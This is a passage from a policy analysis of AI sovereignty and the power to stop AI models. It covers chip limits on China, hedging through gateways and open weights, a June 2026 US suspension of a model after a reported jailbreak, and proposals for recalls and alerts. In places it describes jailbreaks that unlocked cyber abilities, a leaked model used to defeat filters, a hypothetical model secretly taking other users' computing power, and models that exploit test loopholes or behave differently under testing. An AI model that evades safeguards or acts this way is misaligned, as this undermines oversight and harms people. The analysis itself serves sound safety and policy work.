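The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks whether the evidence supports a planned law, also gave the act's impact assessment a negative second opinion, but it allowed the work to proceed (Regulatory Scrutiny Board, *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act*, 2026). Some non-EU companies consider the act discriminatory. The final text could therefore be stricter or weaker than the June draft, and a European agency worried about a cutoff next year has to prepare without the act.

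### How chips limit China

China has plenty of electricity, a large domestic market and its own chip designer, and the state has planned computing capacity for years. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that one national project aimed to reach 300 exaflops, or 300 billion billion calculations a second, in 2025. But China has far less computing power for AI than the United States, mainly because US export controls restrict its access to advanced chips and the means of making them.

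In Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study Huawei's large campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. They counted the rooftop cooling units and estimated how much heat these could remove, which indicates how much power the computers inside can draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings.

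By their estimate, about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones are running there. A 910C does about 76% as much work as Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, and Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 each do about 2.5 times as much as an H100. The whole campus is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, so about 32,000 B200s or B300s could replace it.

The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. Matching it with 910C chips would take:

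14 × 81,000 ÷ 0.76 = about 1.5 million chips

Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of them to all its customers by the end of March 2026. The Horinger estimate has a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

The difference exists because Huawei can't make enough good chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, across all its products, will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Money and construction don't explain the difference. The Horinger campus has cost about $6.4 billion so far, and its first building went from cleared land to operation in about 20 months, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

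China is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei can use in 2026, and Epoch AI expects that gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But by then each gigabyte in an Nvidia chip will support nine times as much computing as one in a Huawei chip, up from nearly three times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. Chinese chips also have less reliable software, so developers in China still prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

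The best Chinese open-weight models are still only months behind the best American models, partly because Chinese companies rent computers abroad. In 2026 they have remote access to foreign cloud capacity equal to about 1 million H100s, more than 12 times that of the Horinger campus, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post. The French AI and Digital Council also considers it almost certain that Chinese developers caught up partly through distillation, by training their models on the answers of American ones.

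China has withstood American restrictions on advanced chips for several years. So far, the restrictions have mostly reduced how much computing it can do, which limits how many users it can serve and how many experiments its researchers can run. If the United States also managed to cut Chinese customers off from foreign cloud services, model quality could suffer much more.

Smaller states have even less chance of making their own AI chips. They can buy spare processors while suppliers will still sell to them, choose software that runs on more than one make of chip, and agree with neighbours to share machines in an emergency. These measures would delay the effects of a dispute but wouldn't make these states independent.

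### Self-sufficiency or a choice of suppliers

Cedrik Neike of Siemens would rather have a choice of suppliers than make everything in Europe, and told Reuters that people often confuse sovereignty with self-sufficiency. The German software company SAP and the French IT company Sopra Steria also argued for diversification over isolation, Marchandon reports. All three companies sell products that work with foreign technology, so they would lose business if Europe closed its market. Their argument still has merit, because a country that makes everything itself depends on its own weakest supplier.

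The French Council doesn't propose closing the market either. It calls for "open" digital autonomy and would welcome foreign staff. It disagrees with Neike's approach mainly over whether Europe can rely on foreign frontier models if it has several to choose from.

For everyday work, the evidence favours Neike. Mistral Large 4 performed about as well as Claude Fable 5.2 on professional tasks in Amazon's tests, so a ministry could use it for those tasks in place of an American model without paying for a new one. The Council has the better argument about the hardest work, such as rebuilding whole programs, where both Mistral's model and the best Chinese one fell far behind. A government that lost access to the strongest American models could have several substitutes, none of them good enough for such work.

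A European frontier programme would take years to close that gap, if it ever did. Electron Libre's *Fable 5* argues that Europe has plenty of plans but lacks technological results. The Innovator reports that the Commission has launched 92 AI initiatives since 2024. The Future Society's report recommends that Europe first decide which layers it has to control and which it can safely buy.

Cost is another reason to be selective. Mukherjee and Marchandon report in *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France* that European clouds can cost up to 40% more. If a government spends €1 billion a year on American cloud services, moving everything could cost an extra €400 million a year, while moving the most important 30% would cost up to €120 million extra. That 30% would include emergency services and tax collection, and the government could use some of the €280 million it saved to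 store and test open-weight models.

For most governments, a tested backup model on domestically operated machines is probably a better first purchase than a frontier model. With spare processors and staff who have practised the switch, it would keep essential services running through an American cutoff. It wouldn't replace a model like Mythos 5. Only a group of countries could plausibly afford to try building a replacement, and they would need a secure supply of chips before they started.

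## Which powers to stop a model each hedge weakens

A tested backup model on domestic machines would keep a ministry working through an American cutoff, whatever the reason for it. How much such a hedge weakens the power to stop a model depends on what someone wants to stop. Suppose Washington stopped a hosted model because criminals were using it to break into hospitals' computers. The ministry's backup would do no harm if it could draft letters but couldn't find software flaws. But if it were just as good at finding flaws and anyone could download it, the criminals would switch to it too, and the order would achieve little.

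### Four powers and four hedges

The off switch combines four powers:

- stopping one faulty model, such as a version that has begun to write insecure code
- stopping one abusive customer, such as a gang that uses a model for fraud
- removing a dangerous capability from general use, so that only vetted people can use any model to, say, find unrepaired flaws in software
- halting advanced AI broadly, by stopping every developer's strongest models and the training of new ones

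*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what a provider can do when a model proves dangerous after release. The provider can block individual users or admit only approved ones, limit the number of requests, remove features or filter answers, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. The plan covers only models that a provider hosts, because providers largely can't enforce such restrictions once people have the weights.

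A single provider can use these tools against a faulty model or an abusive customer, but removing a capability requires every provider with a comparable model to act. A broad halt also needs governments, or at least an industry-wide agreement. In one of the paper's invented cases, a company discovers that its model has been secretly taking computing power from other users' requests. The company shuts the model down, then presses for a ban on releasing any new model that took more than 70% as much computing power to train as the faulty one, until there is a test for such behaviour.

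The table shows how each hedge affects each power.

| Power | Gateway to hosted models | Contract terms | Self-hosting | Sovereign programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one faulty model | Intact: the provider can switch it off, and the work moves to a substitute | Slightly weaker if a promise of availability has no safety exception | Lost to the developer for that copy; the owner can still stop it | Moves from the foreign developer to the state if the state holds the weights |
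| Stop one abusive customer | Weaker: the customer can turn to the next provider | Slightly weaker: reviews and time to fix a breach can delay a ban | Lost, unless the customer rents machines from a company that closes its account | The state can cut off its own users, but no outsider can cut off the state |
| Remove a dangerous capability | Weaker: users reach the next capable model at once, so every provider has to act | Intact, unless the contract stops the provider from refusing requests | Lost for models that people have already downloaded | Weaker: every government with such a model has to agree |
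| Halt advanced AI broadly | Intact: an order to all providers works as before | Intact: the law overrides the contract | Partly weaker: old copies keep running, but training new models still takes many chips | Much weaker: more governments have to agree, though most still buy foreign chips |

A gateway can't keep a hosted model running after the provider has stopped it. It sends the work to another model, which is usually what everyone wants if the first one is merely faulty, unless both models share the fault. In the invented case above, the company also keeps its earlier models offline until it has checked them for the same behaviour. A gateway that falls back to an older version would send work to those unchecked models, so the company would have to withdraw them all at once.

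Gateways do more to weaken control over abusive customers. A customer banned by one provider can carry on with another, which may not know about the ban. A customer can also split an attack between several companies, so that none sees enough to become suspicious. The data that Anthropic keeps for 30 days helps it study jailbreaks of Fable 5, but doesn't show what a customer asks a rival's model. If the gateway resells models under its own keys, the provider may not know who the customer is. But a reseller that does know who the customer is can shut them out of all its models at once, which no single provider can do.

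Work spread over several American providers is still within the US government's reach. Sobhan reported that in June 2026 this reach extended to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Contract terms mostly delay a stop, and a well-drafted exception can prevent the delay. O'Brien and colleagues recommend exempting safety stops from uptime promises, so that a provider doesn't feel pressure to restart a dangerous model. The ban on refusals in the US government's draft purchasing clause of March 2026 would have gone much further by removing the provider's control over dangerous uses by federal agencies, even though the provider would still have held the only copy of the weights.

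Self-hosting takes away the provider's power to shut off that copy of the model, but the owner can still do so. The Munich insurer would turn its model off as soon as its letters started to contain errors, while a criminal gang would have no reason to. Even a well-meaning owner can act on a warning only if it knows the warning applies to it. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) found in a September 2026 survey that 27% of responding enterprises could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight.

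If the owner rents its machines, the cloud company can also stop the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that most large AI services run on cloud companies' computers, so these companies could help trace a harmful model to whoever is running it and shut it down. Their paper suggests, for example, identity checks or reporting for new customers who rent more than 1,000 chips for three months. That would catch a large public service but not a small group of attackers, since eight chips can be enough to run even a model as large as Kimi K3.

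Downloaded models could also weaken control over hosted ones. In another of the paper's invented cases, people use a leaked model to devise prompts that defeat the filters on a stronger hosted model. The provider can't repair the filters fast enough, so it shuts its model down. It cuts off even trusted customers, because the leaked model could help attackers take over their accounts.

The best time to remove a dangerous capability from an open-weight model is before publication. Moonshot tried this by leaving cybersecurity material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test, but the model was still far from harmless.

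Sovereign programmes most weaken the power to impose a broad halt. If three governments control all the advanced models, and each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing to stop, the chance that all three agree is 0.8³, or 51%. With ten governments it is 11%. The inputs are invented, and real governments influence one another. Most national programmes still need American chips, so the United States could slow the training of new models abroad, even though it couldn't stop those already running there.

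### What the June 2026 suspension stopped

The US order of June 2026 stopped one product completely, but the other models that product's customers used stayed available. It's less clear that the order removed a dangerous capability from general use.

During the suspension, Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report, which had led to the order. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. The report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic named could produce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

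If these results are right, an attacker who lost Fable 5 on June 12 could have done the same work the next morning with a competing model. The US government could also have ordered Anthropic and OpenAI to withdraw their models with the same ability, but it had no such power over Moonshot in Beijing.

The eventual repair solved only part of this problem. When Fable 5's new classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8. That model was among those that found the same vulnerabilities, so the user may still get an answer unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards prevent it.

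Anthropic had a strong interest in showing that the order was pointless. It had confidentially filed to go public that month, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. In the Fortune report *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) warned that the order could make investors less enthusiastic.

The comparison was also narrow. Anthropic described the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed as few, minor and already known. Models that all pass an easy test can still differ greatly on a hard one. Anthropic says Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The dispute is over whether the jailbreak gave users of Fable 5 access to those abilities.

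Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials believed Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had received no details in the first call and had never refused to fix anything.

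An official also told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. The formal legal ground was different, since the letter relied partly on a rule against exports that might reach foreign military-intelligence services, according to HEAL Security. In July, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global reported.

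If the officials were right about the workaround, the suspension made sense even with substitutes available. No other public model had the full abilities of Mythos 5, so switching off Fable 5 could have kept those abilities from attackers while agencies repaired their systems. If Anthropic was right, attackers could easily get elsewhere anything the order denied them.

The published evidence favours Anthropic, at least on the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic named the models it had compared and said what they could do. It also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre considered both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Kessler cited the same centre as the source of the government's assessments, but S&P Global's account of the hearing contains no results from those assessments. A determined attacker might still have been able to get more out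 of Fable 5 than Amazon's researchers did.

Stopping a model can delay access to its abilities even if competitors will soon catch up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models can handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Withdrawing the leading model could therefore limit access to abilities that other models lack for a few months at most. That is long enough for repairs that take a few weeks, but a permanent ban would stop being effective once open models caught up.

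The June order fell far short of a broad halt, but Anthropic argued that the reasoning behind it could lead to one. Since no model fully resists jailbreaks, withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments", Anthropic wrote.

### Why substitutes can make a stop more likely

Hedging can also strengthen the power to stop a model, because a shutdown does less damage when customers have an alternative. O'Brien and colleagues expect this damage to grow as more people depend on AI models, and warn that in some industries a shutdown could cost lives. They give two early examples of quick withdrawals. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before either had many users who depended on it.

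In 2026, the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. The dispute was over contract terms, so safety didn't require a faster removal. But a department that takes months to remove a model would find it hard to stop using one in an emergency.

Suppose a widely used model will cause harm worth 100 units if it keeps running, and switching it off will cause disruption worth 120. A government that compares the two will leave it on. Now suppose most customers have a tested substitute, which cuts the disruption to 30. The decision then depends on how much harm the substitutes would cause.

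| Situation | Harm averted | Disruption | Net benefit of stopping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No substitutes | 100 | 120 | −20 | Leave it on |
| Weaker substitutes | 90 | 30 | +60 | Stop it |
| Equally dangerous substitutes | 10 | 30 | −20 | Leave it on |

If only weaker substitutes are available, attackers can still do a tenth of the harm, so stopping the model averts 90 of the 100 units of harm. If the substitutes are equally dangerous, nearly all the misuse moves to them, and stopping the model averts only 10 units. If stopping the model causes 30 units of disruption, it is worthwhile as long as less than 70% of the harm moves elsewhere.

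Good substitutes also allow a government to act on weaker evidence. Suppose officials think there is a 40% chance that the model is dangerous. With weaker substitutes, a stop averts an expected 0.4 × 90 = 36 units of harm, which is more than the 30 units of disruption. Without substitutes, the stop wouldn't be worthwhile even if officials were certain the model was dangerous. Acting this early leads to more false alarms. If the officials' estimates are accurate, 60% of such stops will be unnecessary, and customers will bear the disruption each time.

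The June suspension fits this argument, but it is weak evidence that substitutes were decisive. The government acted three days after Fable 5's release, when older Claude models and rivals' models were available. However, the officials who spoke to Axios and Fox Business talked about the danger and Anthropic's behaviour, not how easily customers could manage without the model.

Easy switching may make a provider itself more reluctant to stop a model, because customers who move to a rival may stay there, whereas customers with no substitute have to wait and will probably come back. O'Brien and colleagues worry that a careful company would lose business this way to less careful ones. They suggest that providers could pool money to cover part of the losses of a company that has to withdraw a model, as shipowners do for large claims. The loss of business may be small, since only 8% of the migrations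 in Kim's study of retired models went to another provider, but a dangerous fault might drive away more customers than a routine retirement does.

O'Brien and colleagues want providers to require customers to have fallbacks, especially in critical infrastructure. They suggest an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff, all of which are likely to be less capable of harm than the model they replace. But a business that hedges for commercial reasons usually wants the strongest rival model it can find, which keeps its work going at full quality but is more likely to give attackers the same dangerous ability as the original.

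### How widely businesses have hedged

Most large businesses already use several models. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which analyses data from more than a thousand of the monitoring company's customers, found that over 70% of organisations used three or more models, though some of these may come from the same provider. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that 81% of surveyed chief information officers were using at least three model families, up from 68% a year earlier.

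That figure includes models that companies were only testing, which can make a large difference. According to a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, 44% of enterprises used Anthropic's models in production, and more than 63% used them in production or testing.

The login company Okta found that more than half of its enterprise customers used AI products from more than one company in June 2026. Okta counts office and programming tools as well as chatbots. A company whose staff write documents in Microsoft 365 and whose programmers use Claude counts as having two suppliers, even if neither product could replace the other. The finding doesn't show how many companies could switch if they had to.

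Use of open-weight models is growing quickly from a smaller base. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that their share of tokens in an index by the data company Databricks rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November. The index covers more than 10,000 organisations that send requests through Databricks' gateway (Le Monde Informatique, *IA en entreprise*, 2026). Companies with a gateway can change models more easily than others, so the share may be lower elsewhere.

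A broader estimate is indeed lower. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on business spending, draws on a September survey of 400 American decision-makers. Menlo is a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives open models' share as 19%, up from 11% a year earlier. The growth rates in the report show that this is a share of tokens.

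Open models' share of the money is much smaller, because they cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens, compared with $0.70 for closed models. For every 100 million tokens, companies would pay:

- Open models: 19 × $0.13 = $2.47
- Closed models: 81 × $0.70 = $56.70

Open models therefore receive only about 4% of what companies spend on tokens.

Neither share measures how much work is beyond a provider's reach. Many companies buy open-weight models as a hosted service, and the host can end that service. Menlo found that 10% of AI developers trained models further for their own purposes, and that 91% of those relied on outside partners. These partners can also refuse to serve an abusive customer, although they can't recall a copy of the model that the customer has taken away.

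The share of open models will probably keep growing. In a Capgemini survey, 58% of the 259 executives who answered a question about their range of models expected to use more open-weight AI (EconoTimes, *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use*, 2026).

### Whether using a chokepoint drives others to build around it

Each time a model is shut off, customers may have another reason to protect themselves against future shutoffs. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, describe a similar power in other global networks. Money and information tend to flow through a few hubs, because a hub becomes more useful as more people connect to it. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut off its adversaries, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments.

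A state can exploit the hubs in its territory only if it has laws and agencies that can compel the companies running them. When Farrell and Newman wrote, the United States could gather intelligence from American internet companies, but had no suitable way to make them cut others out of the network. The June order suggests that export controls may give the United States such a way for AI models, although whether their use in that case was legal is still disputed.

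Farrell and Newman argue that the more a state exploits its control of a network, the more others will try to isolate themselves from it or build alternatives. After the United States excluded the Chinese company ZTE from its supply chains, China reconsidered its dependence on foreign chips. When Western countries threatened to cut Russia off from SWIFT, Russia became interested in other payment systems. Farrell and Newman think the greatest danger to American power would come from allies, who depend heavily on these networks and have the means to build replacements. But they expect states to stay in a network as long as the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

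Reactions after June 2026 fit the prediction. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) summarises an Agence France-Presse report that the restrictions were increasing businesses' interest in open models, including Chinese ones. The French AI and Digital Council responded to the suspension by calling for European frontier models.

The adoption figures are weaker evidence. The Databricks figures start in July, after the order, so they can't show whether it sped up growth. Low prices and better models would have attracted customers anyway. Companies have also become more dependent on the main American providers. According to Menlo, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 69% of business spending on AI in 2026, up from 50% in 2025. Companies are trying alternatives while paying these three providers more than ever, as one would expect if most still find that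 the benefits outweigh the risk.

Some of the building, including the EU's technology sovereignty package, had begun before the order. Europeans already had reasons to worry about American power over their digital services, such as the sanctions on a judge at the International Criminal Court. This supports the general theory but means the suspension explains only part of Europe's response.

Building around a chokepoint can take many years. China's concern about chips goes back at least to the action against ZTE in 2018, yet Huawei is still far behind Nvidia. Users can replace a model much faster, because they can download one that someone else has already trained. Kahn quotes a cybersecurity researcher who noted that earlier attempts to control software exports, such as the American limits on strong encryption in the 1990s, had generally failed. Open-weight models are similarly hard to control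 because anyone can copy them.

Farrell and Newman describe the oil market as one without a chokepoint, because buyers have many suppliers. The market for routine AI work is becoming similar, since several open and hosted models can draft a letter or sort messages about equally well. For very long programming tasks and advanced cybersecurity, customers still have few good alternatives to the leading American models. The American off switch is therefore weakening first for routine work, where stopping a model matters least for safety. It should remain effective for the most dangerous abilities as long as only a few hosted models have them.

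The alternatives also differ in who can cut off access. If a company replaces one American hosted model with another, the US government can still cut it off. American companies direct 89% of their spending on open models to Chinese ones, with 61% going to Moonshot's Kimi alone. If a company runs one of these models on its own machines, neither the model's developer nor the Chinese government can switch it off remotely. The US government could forbid American companies to use the model, but would have to rely on each of them to comply.

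## Whether a central off switch should be preserved

If a government needs thousands of companies to shut down a model, the shutdown will be slow and probably never complete. Some people therefore want the most dangerous models to stay on servers that a provider can switch off. Others think relying on this power is a mistake, because officials and companies can misuse it and attackers can get around it.

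### The case for preserving it

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, reports that models now distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests more often than before. A model could therefore pass its tests before release and still prove dangerous once customers have it. If the model is hosted, the provider can repair it or stop it for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a repaired version, but can't make anyone install it.

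A provider can also look for misuse across all its customers' requests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer of an open-weight model can neither detect patterns of abuse nor trace an attack to its source. Concordia AI, which specialises in AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models and has little reason to exaggerate their drawbacks.

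Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a dangerous open-weight model, which keeps it from many casual users, but a determined attacker can get a copy from someone who has already downloaded it. Safeguards inside the model offer limited protection. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods of making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Leaving the knowledge out of the original training data works much better, but a user can still supply it later, for instance through a search tool.

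Z.AI's own GLM-5.3, the model that turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, shows the difficulty. The company saw that the model could be dangerous, so it let selected security companies test it first and then opened access more widely. It published the weights last, but nobody can now withdraw them.

A developer that keeps a model hosted can still publish it later, but it can't withdraw a model it has published. That is a good reason to delay publishing a model with a dangerous ability that few others have, but a poor reason to restrict models used for routine tasks such as drafting letters.

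### What developers have promised

An off switch is useful only if someone is prepared to use it, and developers have promised little about when they would. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, but most such efforts remain voluntary.

In the Paris Call, a November 2026 declaration, developers agreed to build "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration lists no danger that would require them to use these mechanisms, and the phrase "within their control" excludes weights that other people have downloaded.

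Anthropic made a narrower promise when it restored Fable 5. If attackers are using a jailbreak to do devastating damage to power grids or banks, Anthropic will start deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it has confirmed the severity. These do not have to include withdrawing the model.

Tse and colleagues want developers to sort models into green, yellow and red zones, and to suspend the release of any in the red zone. If an open-weight model moves into the red zone after release, the framework relies on other organisations, such as the sites that distribute it. None of the three documents commits a developer to withdraw a model at a stated level of danger.

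### The case against relying on it

Officials can stop a model by mistake. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak when it switched off Fable 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If Anthropic's tests of other models were right, the directive brought little benefit and interrupted a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

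Officials can also use their power to punish a company, as a judge found the administration had done with the federal ban on Anthropic. Providers, too, can have commercial reasons to cut off customers. OpenAI's dispute with Cursor began when a competitor bought Cursor, although OpenAI's stated reason was distrust of the new owner. Such decisions matter more when few companies supply the models. Orders to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google alone could interrupt most of the market.

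In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that central control also makes society more fragile. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and oppose "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as a ban on open-weight models. If most applications use the same few models, a flaw in one model can expose every application that uses it, much as computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Windows.

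Nonproliferation also fails all at once if someone steals the weights or finds a much cheaper way to train a similar model. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, although no theft of weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. A hospital, for example, can fix its software, separate its networks and keep backups offline. These measures help against any attacker, whatever model they use. Narayanan and Kapoor also want control held at the lowest practical level, by the people and organisations that use a model.

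Their follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, compares AI with nuclear weapons. Controls on nuclear weapons are partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equally scarce ingredient, and adversaries can match the leading models within months. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run, but they would spend those months strengthening defences.

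They call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. The order of June 2026 did all three. Nobody had publicly reported an attack using Fable 5, the order restricted Anthropic and its customers, and the Commerce Department issued it without review by other departments.

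Resilience is largely untested too. Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence that most of the proposed measures work against AI risks. Known spending is also small compared with investment in AI, although the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan blame slow American policymaking for the lack of progress. Resilience needs laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, while the president can act unilaterally against an AI company. Their view that tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders seems weaker now that GLM-5.3 has turned security fixes into attacks.

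### How much depends on the speed of AI progress

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the assumption of gradual change. The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become capable enough to overturn Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions about its limits. If that happens, a government may need to stop every leading model at once, and good backups in hospitals won't be enough. The two sides wrote a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, but still differ widely on how much AI will change the world in the next decade.

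Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some measures they favour, including open-weight releases, could make it harder to control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously while preparing to change course. But a government that changes course can't take back weights that developers have already published. Emergency powers are also hard to revoke, and Kapoor and Narayanan warn that controls on AI could permanently expand what governments may forbid people to build and publish.

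A person can reject the view that AI is a normal technology and still agree with much of its proponents' advice. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that their policy conclusions may be correct precisely because AI is unusual. It argues that attackers will get better quickly, so defenders can't slow down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also holds that prevention alone isn't enough once a model's weights are public.

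Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can settle the matter by estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Forecasters have no record of similar events to work from, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Officials who can't tell whether a model has a 40% or a 0.4% chance of being dangerous can't usefully multiply that chance by the expected harm. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

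By that standard, the power to stop hosted models is worth keeping, provided the law limits it. It may be the fastest response available if AI changes quickly, and it does little harm if AI changes slowly, as long as officials seldom use it and customers have substitutes for routine work. A general ban on open-weight models is much harder to justify, because researchers and smaller countries would lose a lot even if the danger never appeared.

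### Limiting failover to outages

The proposals below are ways to hedge against withdrawal while keeping some means of stopping a dangerous model. None appears to have been tested as a safety measure in a published trial, though companies and governments already use parts of some.

A gateway can switch models automatically after an outage or a retirement, but hold certain work when a provider withdraws a model for safety reasons. The provider would have to send the reason in a form that software can read, because ordinary error codes are too ambiguous. The gateway's maker would have to program the gateway to respond to that reason, and the customer would have to decide in advance which work to hold.

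Suppose a workflow earns $40,000 a day, of which $4,000 comes from security testing. During an 18-day suspension, the customer would lose:

- Holding only the security work: 18 × $4,000 = $72,000
- Holding everything: 18 × $40,000 = $720,000

Most customers could therefore keep producing letters and reports at a modest cost. The rule would also help when an attacker exploits an honest company's service, for instance by tricking a shop's chatbot into giving hacking advice. Without the rule, the shop's gateway might forward the attacker's requests to a second model with the same weakness.

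An attacker with a private gateway would ignore the rule. The rule would also fail if the provider gave the wrong reason for a withdrawal or didn't know the right one. In June 2026 the government didn't explain its concern in any detail in its letter, so Anthropic could only have passed on a guess.

### Safety-recall clauses that cover substitutes

A customer could promise its providers that, after a safety recall, it won't use another model for the affected work until someone has checked that model for the same danger. Airbag recalls work similarly when they cover every make of car that contains the faulty part. The promise could also cover models the customer runs itself, since it restricts what the customer does, regardless of who holds the weights.

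The customer would be harmed most, because its standby model might be unavailable just when it is needed. Providers would lose sales because of a fault in a rival's model, and a provider could be tempted to declare recalls that hurt its rivals. An independent body, such as a government testing centre, would therefore have to decide which other models a recall covers and test them quickly. Competition law might also hinder such recalls, since it restricts agreements between rivals about when to sell.

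Setting the threshold is the hardest part. A clause covering every model that could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report on Fable 5 would also have stopped security work on the eight other models that Anthropic named.

A scale that Anthropic began drafting in June with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others could provide a better threshold. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
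- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could discover or obtain it

On Anthropic's evidence, the technique in Amazon's report would score low on the first point and probably wouldn't trigger a recall. But providers lose money when they withdraw a model, so they have an interest in a high threshold for recalls, and someone else should have a say in setting it.

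Criminals won't sign a recall clause. Developers could include one in the licences of open-weight models, but Tse and colleagues report that restrictions on use don't reliably carry over when people modify a model and upload it again.

### Stop controls held by the customer

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer local control, which suggests giving each organisation its own off switch. One command would block a model at the gateway, cancel its running jobs and revoke the permissions of any agents that use it. The command would also have to cut off the model for any application that bypasses the gateway. For models built into purchased software, the supplier would have to provide the switch.

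Otherwise an organisation needs little outside help. It pays for the setup, regular drills and someone on call with the authority to stop the model. It also loses work during a stop. The Munich insurer's staff could write letters by hand for about ten days before the backlog became unacceptable. Requiring two people to confirm the command would make an accidental stop less likely but would delay a deliberate one.

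Local switches fail when their owners don't hear about a danger or choose to ignore it. If 1,000 organisations each run a copy of a flawed model and 95% of them stop it within a day, 50 copies are still running. That may be tolerable if the flaw puts mistakes in letters, but if the model can help people break into hospitals' computers, an attacker needs only one copy to do serious harm.

### Incident alerts shared among providers

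Owners are more likely to stop a model in time if someone warns them. A useful alert would name the model version, describe the danger, list other models that may pose the same danger and recommend what to do. Alerts could also help a provider recognise an attacker whom a rival has just banned, though sharing customers' identities would raise privacy problems.

The Paris Call's signers are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". But they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements for sharing information about serious incidents, including between AI companies, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They haven't agreed to send each other alerts, and the declaration sets no deadline and doesn't define a serious incident.

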